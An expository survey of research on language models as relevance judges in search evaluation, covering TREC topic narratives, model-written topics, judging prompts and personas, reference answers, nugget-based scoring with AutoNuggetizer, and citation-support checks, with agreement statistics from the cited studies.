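The researchers in Parry and colleagues' study disagreed about the dysarthria query because each had imagined a different person typing it. A model judge that receives only a query also has to guess who typed it. An evaluator can reduce the guesswork by adding context to the prompt, such as a fuller statement of the need, a list of criteria or the earlier turns of a conversation. Added context changes the model's labels, but doesn't always bring them closer to human labels. Most of the evidence comes from retrieved text, and the few tests on generated answers are small.

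### What a description and a narrative add

A TREC topic has a title, which serves as the query, and two longer fields. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, give the example of "hubble telescope achievements". In outline, the full topic is:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | hubble telescope achievements |
| Description | What the space telescope has achieved since its launch |
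| Narrative | The achievements must be scientific. A text that covers only the telescope's shortcomings and repairs is not relevant |

Suppose the text is "In December 1993, astronauts fitted Hubble with new optics to correct its blurred images." A judge with only the query could fairly call this relevant, since repairing a telescope in orbit was an achievement. With the narrative, the correct label is "not relevant", because the text covers only a fault and its repair. The narrative can also mislead, because an engineering student who typed the same query might want this text, and a judge that followed the narrative would reject it.

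The two fields helped less than this example suggests. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft had an in-house version of GPT-4 label 3,000 retrieved documents from Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004 with about 250 topics. They made 32 prompts by switching five features on and off. Two were the description and the narrative. The others were a request to score two aspects of relevance before the overall score, a sentence giving the model the role of a search quality rater, and an instruction to simulate five judges.

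GPT-4's kappa with the TREC assessors on a two-grade scale was 0.38 when the prompt gave only the query and 0.37 when it also gave the description and narrative. Averaged over all the prompts, the description raised kappa by 0.01 and the narrative by 0.06. The narrative helped most in the weakest prompts, those that also asked for simulated judges, where it added about 0.08, compared with about 0.03 in the rest. Thomas and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may already have had enough information about these subjects to fill in much of what the narrative contained.

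### Topics written by a model

Many newer test collections have no descriptions or narratives because their queries come from search logs, and nobody asked the searchers what they wanted. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could write the missing fields. They produced more than 50,000 topics and 1.7 million judgements, all on retrieved text. Two of their three collections were the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks (DL19 and DL20), with 43 and 54 queries from Bing's logs. The third, Robust04, has human-written topics for comparison.

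Four open models wrote the topics and judged the texts: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30b. The models wrote topics from seven kinds of input: the query alone, or relevant documents, non-relevant documents or both, each with and without the query. The number of example documents of each kind ranged from one to five.

The table gives the main results for gpt-oss-120b. Each cell shows the model's kappa with the human assessors, counting every grade separately, followed by the share of texts the model graded above zero.

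| What the judge received | DL19 | DL20 | Robust04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 0.41, 69% | 0.39, 61% | – |
| Topic a model wrote from the query alone | 0.37, 60% | 0.40, 52% | 0.31, 40% |
| Topic a model wrote from the query, one relevant and one non-relevant document | 0.46, 62% | 0.45, 54% | 0.42, 47% |
| Human-written topic | none exists | none exists | 0.56, 57% |
| *Share the assessors marked relevant* | 44% | 32% | 67% |

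A topic written from the query alone did not bring gpt-oss-120b closer to the assessors overall. Its kappa fell on DL19 and barely moved on DL20. This makes sense, because the model had no new information about the searcher and could only spell out its own guess at what they wanted. Keller and colleagues recommend writing topics with a model whenever no human ones exist, but for this judge the gain in kappa depended on having some documents that people had already labelled.

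With one document of each kind, the model-written topics did help. On DL19, the improvement over the bare query was statistically significant, and three of the four models needed only a single pair of documents to reach significance. On Robust04, however, gpt-oss-120b never scored above 0.44 with a model-written topic, compared with 0.56 with the human one. Qwen3-Next came closer, reaching 0.56 with a model-written topic and 0.60 with the human one.

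Narratives were the hardest part of a topic to reconstruct. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the missing field of a Robust04 topic from the other two, its titles scored 0.58 against the originals on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. Its narratives scored 0.18. A narrative can express the same rule in different words, so low overlap doesn't prove that the rule was wrong. But a rule such as "repairs don't count" is one person's choice, and the title doesn't indicate it.

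Model-written topics also led the judges to mark fewer passages relevant. Across all four models, the share fell from 71% with the query alone to 60% with a full topic on DL19, and from 63% to 51% on DL20. Most of the drop came from the narrative. The judges still accepted far more passages than the assessors, who marked 44% and 32% relevant. The models also agreed more with each other. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on DL19 and from 0.43 to 0.49 on DL20. This increase is only limited evidence of quality, since four models following the same written guess about what the query means would agree more even if the guess were wrong.

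Marking fewer texts relevant is an improvement only if the judge was too lenient before. Two thirds of the Robust04 sample was relevant by design, and gpt-oss-120b was already too strict there with the human topic. The model-written topics made it stricter. On DL19, the assessors gave the two highest grades to 27% of the passages, according to the label counts in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025). With the query alone, gpt-oss-120b gave those grades to 29% of the passages. With the topic written from one pair of documents, it gave them to 18%, which made it too strict with good passages, and it was still too lenient with poor ones.

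Full topics also made the labels slightly fairer to new systems. Keller and colleagues deleted the documents that only one team had found, scored whole result lists again, and compared the old and new rankings. With full topics, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 on DL19 and 0.91 on DL20, compared with 0.76 and 0.88 without them.

The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of topic. On Robust04, the choice of judge accounted for 78% of the variation in kappa among topics that used the query. Qwen3-30b was the worst of the four judges on the two Deep Learning collections and the best on Robust04, so a developer can't assume that a judge chosen on one collection will suit another. The researchers found no sign that models judged better with topics they had written themselves.

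### Why the gains flatten after two or three examples

On Robust04, gpt-oss-120b's kappa was 0.31 with a topic written from the query alone, 0.42 when the writer also saw one relevant and one non-relevant document, and 0.43 with two of each. It was 0.44 with three, four or five of each. For most of the other ways of writing topics, scores also rose little after two or three documents, although the highest score usually came at five.

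Keller and colleagues did not test why this happens. The most likely explanation is that the model uses the examples mainly to learn where the line between relevant and non-relevant falls, and it learns most of that from the first pair. One relevant document alone raised kappa by 0.05 and one non-relevant document by 0.02, but the two together raised it by 0.11. A second relevant document will often resemble the first, and the model has to compress everything it is given into a short topic anyway. The explanation also fits the results without the query, where extra pairs kept helping, presumably because the model had to work out the subject as well as the line.

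Examples can also be put directly in the judge's prompt, but they are less dependable there. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues tested this in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (2024), using GPT-3.5 on passages retrieved for TREC iKAT, a track on conversational search. Without an example, the model's agreement with the assessors on a two-grade scale was 0.49, measured by kappa. It rose to 0.54 when the prompt included the organisers' ideal answer to the question, marked with the top grade of 4. It fell to 0.45 when the prompt instead included two passages drawn at random from those the assessors had labelled, one relevant and one not.

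Including the ideal answer in the prompt seems to have led GPT-3.5 to give more 4s. With it, the model gave a 4 to 222 of the 917 test passages, while the assessors had given a 4 to only 23. Having a 4 as the only example may have made the model more likely to give that score. But Abbasiantaeb and colleagues don't report the same count for the prompt without an example, so the model may have given as many 4s anyway.

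Training Llama 3, a small open model, on 3,852 labelled passages raised its kappa from 0.13 to 0.73, far above anything GPT-3.5 achieved. However, every query in the test also appeared in the training data with at least one relevant and one non-relevant passage. The model had therefore been trained on examples of what the assessors accepted for each query, so its score doesn't show how well it would judge passages for a new query.

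### Explicit criteria, and how they are worded

In Thomas and colleagues' experiment, asking GPT-4 to score two aspects of the document before giving an overall score helped far more than including the description or narrative. The aspects were how well the document matched the likely intent and how trustworthy it was. Scoring them raised kappa by 0.21 on average, and from 0.38 to 0.60 when the prompt otherwise gave only the query. The best prompt combined the aspects with the description and narrative and reached 0.64. The prompt didn't define either aspect in detail, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that working in steps mattered more than the particular aspects.

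The wording of the instructions had about as large an effect as the aspects did. Thomas and colleagues paraphrased their best prompt 42 times without changing its meaning, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. Nothing in the paraphrases showed which would do well. A difference in kappa of a few hundredths between two prompts is therefore poor evidence that one contains better information.

Researchers can address this by testing several wordings against a sample of human labels. In each of 1,000 trials, Thomas and colleagues chose the best of the 32 prompts on a random half of their documents, and it always beat the bare-query prompt on the other half. The same instructions also work better with newer models. Keller and colleagues ran the best of the 32 prompts on a range of open models, and all but two matched or beat the original kappa of 0.64. The highest was 0.80, although the Robust04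 labels have been public for two decades and may have been in the models' training data.

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, extended the idea of aspects by giving each criterion its own prompt. Llama 3 8B graded retrieved passages from 0 to 3 on exactness (how precisely the passage answers the query), topicality (whether it is about the whole subject of the query), coverage (how much of the passage is about the query) and contextual fit (whether it gives useful background). A fifth prompt turned the four grades into one label.

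One of their queries was "do larger lobsters become tougher when cooked?" The first passage warned that overcooked lobster tails turn tough and chewy. The second quoted a food expert who preferred the knuckle to the tail. Llama gave both passages a 1 for exactness and a 2 for topicality, but the first scored higher on coverage and contextual fit. Llama's final labels matched the assessors', with a 2 for the first passage and a 1 for the second. Separate grades make it easy to see which criteria led to the different labels. They also show that criteria can mislead. Neither passage mentions the size of the lobster, yet the first was labeled 2, which is supposed to mean that it contains some answer.

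Over 4,412 passages, Llama's label matched the assessors' 39% of the time and was one grade off another 38%. When the grades were reduced to relevant or non-relevant, kappa was about 0.3. Llama gave a grade of 2 to 2,213 passages, while the assessors gave it to 808. The four criteria also overlapped considerably, as GPT-4o's answers to seven questions did in CrowdRAG-25. Using topicality alone as the label, Farzi and Dietz ranked the competing search systems as well as they did with all four criteria combined. Criteria make a judge easier to inspect, but they did not make its labels accurate here, and with Llama the method took more than five times as long as a single prompt.

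### Earlier conversation and facts about the user

A judge needs the earlier conversation to interpret a question such as "what about the cheaper one?" With those turns, it can work out what "the cheaper one" refers to and whether the reply addresses it. But it first has to recognise whether the question depends on them. If it wrongly links a new question to an earlier subject, it will penalise a good answer for changing the topic.

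*SimXAI* (2026), a study of chatbots that explain another model's predictions, compared a model judge with human annotators. In chats about sentiment analysis, they agreed about 90% of the time on whether a question depended on earlier context, but in chats about predicting heart rates they agreed only 77% of the time. They agreed more than 80% of the time in both kinds of chat on whether the generated answer was coherent with the conversation. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

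Facts about the user can change what counts as a good answer. A prawn recipe may suit most people who want a quick dinner, but not someone with a shellfish allergy. Each iKAT conversation comes with a list of such facts, and Abbasiantaeb and colleagues put them in all their GPT-3.5 prompts. They never ran the same prompts without the facts, so their kappas don't show whether including them helped.

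The judge also has to decide which facts about the user matter for a given request. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) had three people and five models decide whether each of 3,969 user attributes, paired with a prompt, should influence the response. The people consistently agreed with each other more than with the models. The models found most of the attributes that people considered relevant, but largely by selecting too many. A judge that does this might mark down a sound answer about train times for ignoring the user's love of hiking. The study did not measure how the extra attributes affected relevance labels.

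### Giving the judge a persona

Some prompts describe the assessor instead of the user. In Thomas and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-4 that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04 on average. Two studies from 2026, both on retrieved text, tried more elaborate personas.

*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with personas such as an expert in the query's field, a checker of evidence or a professional search rater. It counted the queries on which each persona brought the model closer to the human labels than the same prompt without one. No persona helped consistently. Depending on the persona, GPT-4o moved closer to the human labels on only 20–37% of the DL20 queries and 13–26% of the queries from the 2024 RAG track. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, the figure on DL20 was at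 most 9%.

The largest average gain in the study, 0.04 in weighted kappa for Qwen2.5-72B on DL20, came from personas chosen to be unrelated to the query. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents of state testing, for example, one such persona was skilled in vendor negotiation and supply-chain risk. That persona can't have clarified the information need, so it probably just made the model's grading a little stricter or looser.

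The results for small models may partly reflect the study's design, because the judges read summaries of about 80 tokens instead of the full texts. When Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues tested such summaries a year earlier, GPT-4o's two-grade kappa on the 2024 RAG track was 0.40 with either summaries or full texts, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.38 with full texts to 0.10 with summaries.

*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used personality types as personas. Telling the model to be disagreeable improved its judgments most reliably, raising DeepSeek-v3's kappa from 0.28 to 0.31 on one collection and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.25 to 0.28 on another. Models tend to overrate texts, and a disagreeable persona may just offset that. The gains are real but small, and a developer could probably get as much from rewording the instructions.

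### Reference answers and source documents

To help the judge assess a generated answer, an evaluator can give it a reference answer already accepted as correct, or the source documents that a correct answer should rest on. *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (Pellet, Perez and Puren, 2026) compared the two. The paper's RAG system answered questions about French parliamentary debates and newspapers from 1887. A historian checked 50 of the answers and found 20 correct and 30 incorrect. A judge built on a Cohere model then labelled the same answers, once with a reference answer and once with the source documents.

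| What the judge received | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Kappa with the historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 10 of 20 | 6 of 30 | 0.31 |
| Source documents | 20 of 20 | 16 of 30 | 0.41 |

In both cases the judge agreed with the historian on 34 of the 50 answers, but its errors went in opposite directions. With the reference answer, it rejected half of the correct answers. Many of the questions ask how the press reacted to a debate or how two newspapers differed, and such questions have several good answers. The reference, which a language model wrote while generating the question, is only one of them, so a judge that treats it as the only right answer will reject good alternatives.

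When given the source documents, the judge accepted every correct answer and more than half of the incorrect ones. Its task was to check whether the answer was consistent with the documents, and a consistent answer can still fail to answer the question. Some of the 16 may also have been partly right, because the two-label test counted partial answers as incorrect.

The sample is small, and one historian made all the human judgements, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. The choice between giving the judge a reference answer and giving it source documents should depend on which mistake would do more harm. A reference answer suits questions with one right answer. For open questions, source documents are fairer to unexpected answers but need a separate check that the question was answered.

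### Purposes only the user knows

Somebody could write down all the context described so far. The TREC assessor knew that repairs to Hubble didn't count, and the earlier turns of a conversation are on record. If a judge lacks this information, the evaluator can supply it. The evaluator can't do so when only the user knows what the query was for.

For the dysarthria query, a model could write a fluent narrative for either the patient's sibling or the medical reader, and nothing in the query shows which is right. Adding the wrong narrative would make the judge's labels more consistent but no more useful to the person who searched.

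Keller and colleagues acknowledge that even if a model-written topic leads to nearly the same labels as the original, this is not evidence that it describes the same need. Their method is therefore suitable for producing labels, but they warn against using the topics to study individual searchers.

Human assessors can't infer a private purpose either. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people and models compared generated outputs on behalf of a described type of user. On ordinary prompts, two people agreed 94% of the time, and a person and a model 90%. On prompts rewritten to suit the user, agreement fell to 40% between people and 50% between people and models. The second set was small and the figures vary widely, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The models agreed with each other 100% of the time on those cases, which the researchers had picked because the models agreed on them. Models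 can therefore all agree on what a user would prefer when people given the same description do not.

Bing gets around this by asking the people who searched, as Thomas and colleagues describe. Employees, contractors and members of the public mark results as good, neutral or bad during their own searches or soon after, and Bing keeps these labels with a description of what each person needed. By 2023 the collection contained about 2.5 million pairs of better and worse results. Measured against the searchers' own preferences, GPT-4 with Bing's best prompt was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate than those workers. This suggests that a model can judge what a searcher wanted better than other people can, but Bing needed the searchers' labels to choose the prompt and check that it worked.

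## Judging an answer by the facts it contains and the sources it cites

Unlike Bing, most evaluators can't ask the people who searched, but they can decide in advance which facts a good answer should contain and then check for each one. The judge then only has to decide whether a text mentions, say, that a goldfish tank needs a filter. This spares it from weighing up a whole answer, which GPT-4o did poorly on the CrowdRAG-25 pairs. A separate check compares each sentence with the source it cites.

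### Nuggets and strict vital recall

TREC introduced this method in 2003, before language models were used as judges, to evaluate answers to questions that asked for a definition (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025, *The Great Nugget Recall*). An assessor first reads the relevant documents and lists the *nuggets*, which are short pieces of information, each specific enough for a yes-or-no decision on whether an answer contains it. The assessor marks a nugget as "vital" if a good answer must contain it, and as "okay" if it is useful but not essential. The assessor then reads every system's answer and ticks off the nuggets it contains.

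Suppose the query is "how to look after a goldfish", and a system writes: "Keep goldfish in a large tank, not a bowl. Fit a filter and change some of the water regularly. Feed them a little twice a day. They can live for more than ten years." An invented list of nuggets might give this result:

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish need a large tank, not a bowl | Vital | Fully |
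| The tank needs a filter | Vital | Fully |
| Owners should change a quarter of the water every week | Vital | Partly |
| Tap water needs treatment to remove chlorine | Vital | No |
| Meals should be small, because leftovers foul the water | Vital | Partly |
| Goldfish can live for more than ten years | Okay | Fully |

TREC's main score is *strict vital recall*, the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains in full:

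$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets fully in the answer}}{\text{all vital nuggets}} = \frac{2}{5} = 0.40$$

The sentence about lifespan adds nothing to the score because its nugget is labeled only "okay". The two partial matches add nothing either. If each counted as half, the score would be 0.60, so the rule on partial matches affects the score a good deal even when everyone agrees on the labels.

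A recall score never goes down when an answer gets longer. The system could add that goldfish enjoy chocolate and still score 0.40. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) report in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that longer answers tended to contain more vital nuggets, and that only the 400-word limit restrained this effect. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes a third category, "avoid", for wrong or off-topic content that should lower the score. This works only for mistakes that somebody has anticipated or already seen in an answer.

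### What AutoNuggetizer automates

AutoNuggetizer, a program built for the 2024 RAG track, uses language models to write the nuggets and to look for them in the answers. The full evaluation has three stages, and either people or models can carry out each one.

1. Someone judges which source documents are relevant to the query.
2. Someone writes nuggets from those documents and marks them vital or okay.
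3. Someone assigns the nuggets, which means deciding whether each answer contains each one fully, partly or not at all.

In 2024 the model was GPT-4o, which started with an empty list of nuggets, read the relevant passages in batches, and updated the list after each batch. The list could hold up to 30 nuggets of at most twelve words each. In response to a second prompt, GPT-4o identified which nuggets were vital, and the program kept the 20 most important. GPT-4o then received a third prompt with an answer and up to ten nuggets at a time, and labelled each nugget.

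Some NIST assessors wrote their nuggets from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per topic. Others edited a draft of 30 nuggets from GPT-4o, which took about an hour. Pradeep and colleagues take that hour as a sign that the assessors deliberated, but Dietz warns that people often approve a model's proposals too readily.

In their initial report, Pradeep and colleagues print GPT-4o's answer to one of the 2024 queries, "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", with two sets of nuggets. In the fully automatic version, the answer contained four of nine vital nuggets and scored 0.44. When an assessor edited the nuggets and then assigned them, it contained one of six and scored 0.17.

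Part of the gap comes from the choice of nuggets. For example, GPT-4o rated the exchange of slaves for firearms as vital, while the assessor rated it as okay. But they also disagreed about whether the answer was close enough to a nugget to count. Both lists include, in the same words, the vital nugget that African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. The answer says the rulers took captives to the coast and sold them there, but it doesn't mention forts. GPT-4o marked this nugget as fully present and the assessor marked it as absent, though "partly" would also have been a reasonable label. On firearms, the assessor was more generous, giving full credit for a mention of guns where GPT-4o gave partial credit.

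### TREC 2024: sound rankings, shaky scores on single topics

NIST assessors judged answers from 45 runs on 56 topics. They edited GPT-4o's nuggets for 36 topics and wrote their own for the other 20. They assigned all the nuggets by hand. Pradeep and colleagues compared these results with those of the fully automatic version, using Kendall's tau on strict vital recall.

On the topics with edited nuggets, the two rankings of the 45 runs had a tau of 0.887, which means about 56 of the 990 pairs of runs changed order. Voorhees found a similar change when she swapped one human assessor for another. On the topics with nuggets that people wrote from scratch, tau was 0.727, or about 135 pairs. Some of the difference is due to this second set having fewer topics, since tau was also lower, at 0.826, on a set of 20 topics with edited nuggets. The rest may have arisen because the editors started from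 GPT-4o's draft, which would have made their lists more like its own. The higher figure therefore probably makes the automatic method look slightly better than it is.

Agreement was much weaker on single topics. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the runs separately for each topic with edited nuggets, tau averaged 0.490, so about a quarter of the pairs of runs were in the opposite order. They conclude that the automatic method is inadequate for working out what went wrong with a particular answer.

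Agreement on single topics improved when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only assigned them. The average per-topic tau rose from 0.490 to 0.662. When every combination of topic and run counted as a separate observation, tau rose from 0.328 to 0.599. The pattern was similar when people wrote the nuggets from scratch.

This gain came when both sides used the same nuggets. Sharing a list makes two scores agree more, even if that list is no better than the separate ones. The result shows that more of the disagreement came from deciding what a good answer should contain than from finding it in the text. A developer who wants to match what the assessors consider important therefore has good reason to let the assessors choose the nuggets.

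GPT-4o was also stricter than the assessors. The assessors labeled 35.6% of the edited nuggets as fully present in the answers, compared with 27.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o labeled 18.7% of the nuggets as "partly" present, nearly three times the assessors' 6.6%. No second assessor labeled the same nuggets, so there is no rate of disagreement between humans to compare these differences with.

### TREC 2025: three ways to replace people

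The 2025 queries, which TREC calls narratives, were two or three sentences long. A language model wrote them by combining clusters of related queries. One narrative was about how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset were changing. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it split each narrative into at most ten *sub-narratives*, such as "inclusion in sports". People reviewed the sub-narratives.

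This allowed a second score, sub-narrative coverage, which is the share of sub-narratives for which the answer fully contains at least one nugget. In a worked example from Upadhyay and colleagues, an answer on sport fully contained one of three vital nuggets, for a strict vital recall of 0.33. It also fully contained an okay nugget on another subject, so it covered two of the four sub-narratives, for a coverage of 0.50.

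In the 2025 version of AutoNuggetizer, four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, wrote nuggets. GPT-4.1 then merged their lists and assigned the nuggets. For 22 narratives, Upadhyay and colleagues compared three versions of the process with the most manual one, in which assessors judged the sources, edited the nuggets and assigned them. The table shows strict vital recall for two runs, Kun-Third from team RMIT-IR and "combined" from team WaterlooClarke. The last column averages the 20 runs scored in all four versions.

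| Who judged the sources | Who wrote the nuggets | Who assigned them | Kun-Third | combined | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Models, then people edited | People | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| People | Models, then people edited | Model | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| People | Models | Model | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Models | Models | Model | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Upadhyay and colleagues found that strict vital recall scores agreed least with the manual version when every step was automated. Agreement was better when people judged the sources, and best when the models' only task was to assign the nuggets.

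Among the 20 runs, Kun-Third ranked first in the manual version, second when GPT-4.1 assigned the edited nuggets, fifth when models also wrote the nuggets, and joint first when everything was automatic. In those same four versions, it led "combined" by seven points, led by six, trailed by two, and tied. The fully automatic version would therefore not have helped a developer choose between these two systems, although Kun-Third was clearly ahead in the manual version.

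The scores changed even more than the ranks. All 20 runs scored higher in every automated version than in the manual one. Kun-Third's score rose from 0.39 to 0.48 when a different assigner judged the same answers against the same nuggets. A score of 0.48 therefore means little unless the reader knows who assigned the nuggets, and it would be a mistake to compare it with a manual score from another team.

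The fully automatic average, 0.32, is closer to the manual average of 0.25 than the other two are, but this seems to be luck, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. Automatic assignment raised the average by about 0.09 and automatic nuggets by another 0.05, while automatic judgements of the sources then lowered it by about 0.07.

The assigner's error also changed direction between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 GPT-4o marked fewer nuggets as fully present than the assessors did, and in 2025 GPT-4.1 must have marked more. The reason is unclear because the model, the assessors and the queries had all changed. A correction based on the 2024 results would have increased the error in the 2025 scores.

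Human editing of the nuggets had only a small benefit for the ranking of whole runs. By a count from the published scores, which are rounded to two decimals, the fully automatic version put 15 of the 190 pairs of runs in the opposite order to the manual version, compared with 14 when models only assigned the edited nuggets. Editing helped mainly on single narratives, where it brought the automatic scores much closer to the manual ones. For sub-narrative coverage, the fully automatic ranking of runs was closer to the manual ranking than the one with edited nuggets was.

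### When assignment is the weak step

The TREC RAG results suggest that people should choose the nuggets and a model should assign them. That works only if the model assigns them well, and another 2025 TREC track gives reason for caution. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which systems wrote reports from news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. The assessors wrote each nugget as a question with one or more acceptable answers, and averaged 16 questions per request. In an earlier trial round, models had turned the assessors' highlighted passages into more than 140 questions per request, far more than a 2,000-character report could answer.

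Llama 3 70B, an open model, then scored the reports using the assessors' own nuggets. Its ranking of the runs on nugget coverage had a tau of only 0.549 with the manual ranking, so more than a fifth of the pairs of runs changed order. The rules were stricter than in the RAG track, since a nugget counted only if the sentence's citations also supported it, and an error in either check could change the result. The manual standard was also flawed, because a mistake in assigning the work meant that the assessors never labelled 7,961 of the 25,032 sentence-source pairs, and GPT-5 Mini labelled them instead.

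Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, tested whether a model could also write the question-and-answer nuggets. Questions have an advantage over statements because one question about the Statue of Liberty's height can accept both "305 feet" and "93 meters", which a list of statements might count as two nuggets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the candidates, and a trained classifier picked 20 per topic.

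When the same program assigned both the model's nuggets and the assessors' nuggets, the two resulting rankings of runs had a tau of 0.734. Compared with the fully manual ranking, the ranking from the model's nuggets had a tau of 0.505, and the ranking from the assessors' nuggets had a tau of 0.578. Replacing the assessors' nuggets with the model's therefore lowered tau by about 0.07. Most of the gap from perfect agreement remained even with the assessors' nuggets, so assignment was the bigger problem on these reports.

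### Whether the source supports the sentence

A nugget score doesn't show where an answer's facts came from. *Conversational Gold* (2025), which tested personalised conversational search, reports a negative correlation between nugget recall and groundedness, the extent to which a response is based on the passages the system received. A model can supply correct facts from its training data and attach unrelated citations.

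The RAG track therefore checks support separately, with the three labels described earlier. Full support earns a weight *s* of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0, and two scores follow:

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{\sum s}{\text{citations judged}}, \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum s}{\text{sentences in the answer}}$$

The goldfish answer has four sentences. If the first sentence's source supports it fully, the second's supports it partly, the third has no citation, and the fourth cites a page about cats, the weights add up to 1.5. Weighted precision is 1.5/3 = 0.50 and weighted recall is 1.5/4, or about 0.38. Poor citations lower both precision and recall, and uncited sentences also lower recall.

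A run can score well on support and poorly on content, or the reverse. In 2025 the run with the highest support under human judgement, "no-llm-refined" from the team WING-II, had a weighted precision of 0.84 but a strict vital recall of 0.06, the lowest of the 20 runs with manual nugget scores. Its name suggests that no language model wrote the text, and sentences copied from a source are easy to support. Kun-Third, the best of the 20 on vital nuggets, had a weighted precision of 0.36.

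In 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues also had gpt-oss-120b judge whether the cited sources supported the answers. It ranked the runs much as the assessors did but gave nearly all of them higher scores. For example, Kun-Third's weighted precision was 0.36 under the assessors' judgments and 0.50 under the model's.

### When the human judge may be the one who is wrong

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and GPT-4o judge whether a passage supports a sentence. NIST assessors labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs on 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The assessors and GPT-4o gave the same label 56% of the time, a kappa of about 0.33. Run rankings again agreed far better than individual labels, with a tau of 0.88 for weighted precision and 0.89 for weighted recall.

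GPT-4o gave a higher label than the assessor in 31% of cases and a lower one in 13%, so it was usually the more lenient when they disagreed. One generated sentence stated that Taylor Swift became less naive and more discerning about relationships as she matured. The cited article quotes a source who called her "way less naive" after a break-up. GPT-4o labeled this partial support, while the assessor labeled it no support. Partial support means that the passage backs some of the information in the sentence, so GPT-4o's label seems better here.

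On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and exact agreement rose to 72%. The labels may have helped the assessors, or the assessors may have deferred to them. But the run-level tau was lower on these topics, at 0.79 and 0.82, perhaps because there were fewer of them.

Thakur and colleagues then took 537 of the cases where GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed and had an independent person label them from scratch. On the topics where the assessors had worked unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time (kappa 0.29) and with the assessor 31% of the time (kappa −0.03). On the other topics, the figures were 52% (kappa 0.27) and 37% (kappa 0.07).

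The assessors sometimes missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and they occasionally labelled a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it at all. Thakur and colleagues suspect that in those cases the assessors were relying on what they already knew. GPT-4o made different mistakes. It treated police and security specialists as the same, overlooked the ends of long sentences, and labelled sentences as partially supported when they matched only the general theme of the passage.

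These results don't show that GPT-4o is generally more accurate than an assessor. The sample contained only disagreements, so the low kappas don't measure agreement on ordinary sentences, and GPT-4o failed to match the independent judge about half the time. Part of the result is also explained by strictness, because the independent judge was the most lenient of the three and GPT-4o was closer to that standard than the assessors were. The judge gave full support to half of the cases, while GPT-4o labelled about half as partial and the assessors labelled 47% as none. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o at a kappa of up to 0.60, but models can make the same systematic mistakes. The study does undermine the practice of counting every disagreement with a single assessor's label as the model's error.

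### What the lists leave out

An answer can contain all the listed facts and still be worse for the person who asked than another answer. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared nugget scores with users' votes on Search Arena, a public website where people enter a query, see answers from two search-equipped models, and vote for the better one. GPT-4.1 wrote nuggets for 5,103 of these pairs of answers and scored both answers in each pair.

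When users preferred the first answer, the nugget scores also favoured it in 54.7% of cases. When users preferred the second, the figure was 52.5%. This agreement is clearly better than guessing among three possible outcomes, but in almost half of the cases the scores were nearly tied or favoured the other answer. Agreement was practically the same when GPT-4.1 wrote the nuggets from the two answers alone, without the source pages.

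One user typed only "Potatoes". The first answer covered the history and nutritional value of potatoes, and the second covered varieties and ways to cook them. The first had the higher nugget score, but the user preferred the second. Both answers were relevant, but the user was probably thinking about a meal, which a list of facts about potatoes could not show. The answer that the user rejected had the higher nugget score in 19% of contests with ambiguous queries, compared with 15% for queries that mainly needed knowledge. The difference is modest, and there were only 196 ambiguous queries. Users can also prefer an answer for poor reasons, such as a confident tone, so not every mismatch is a fault in the nugget scores.

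People can build some of the reader's needs into the list if they know who the reader is. Each RAGTIME request includes the reader's background as well as a question. In one, an archaeologist leading an expedition wants theories about how the Inca built Machu Picchu. The assessors chose nuggets for that person, and for 11 of the questions they wrote a second background, so the same question could call for different facts. Lawrie and colleagues report results only for whole runs, which don't show how well systems adapted to the two readers. The RAG track's narratives have no such background, and a model wrote them, so assessors had no real person's needs to check.

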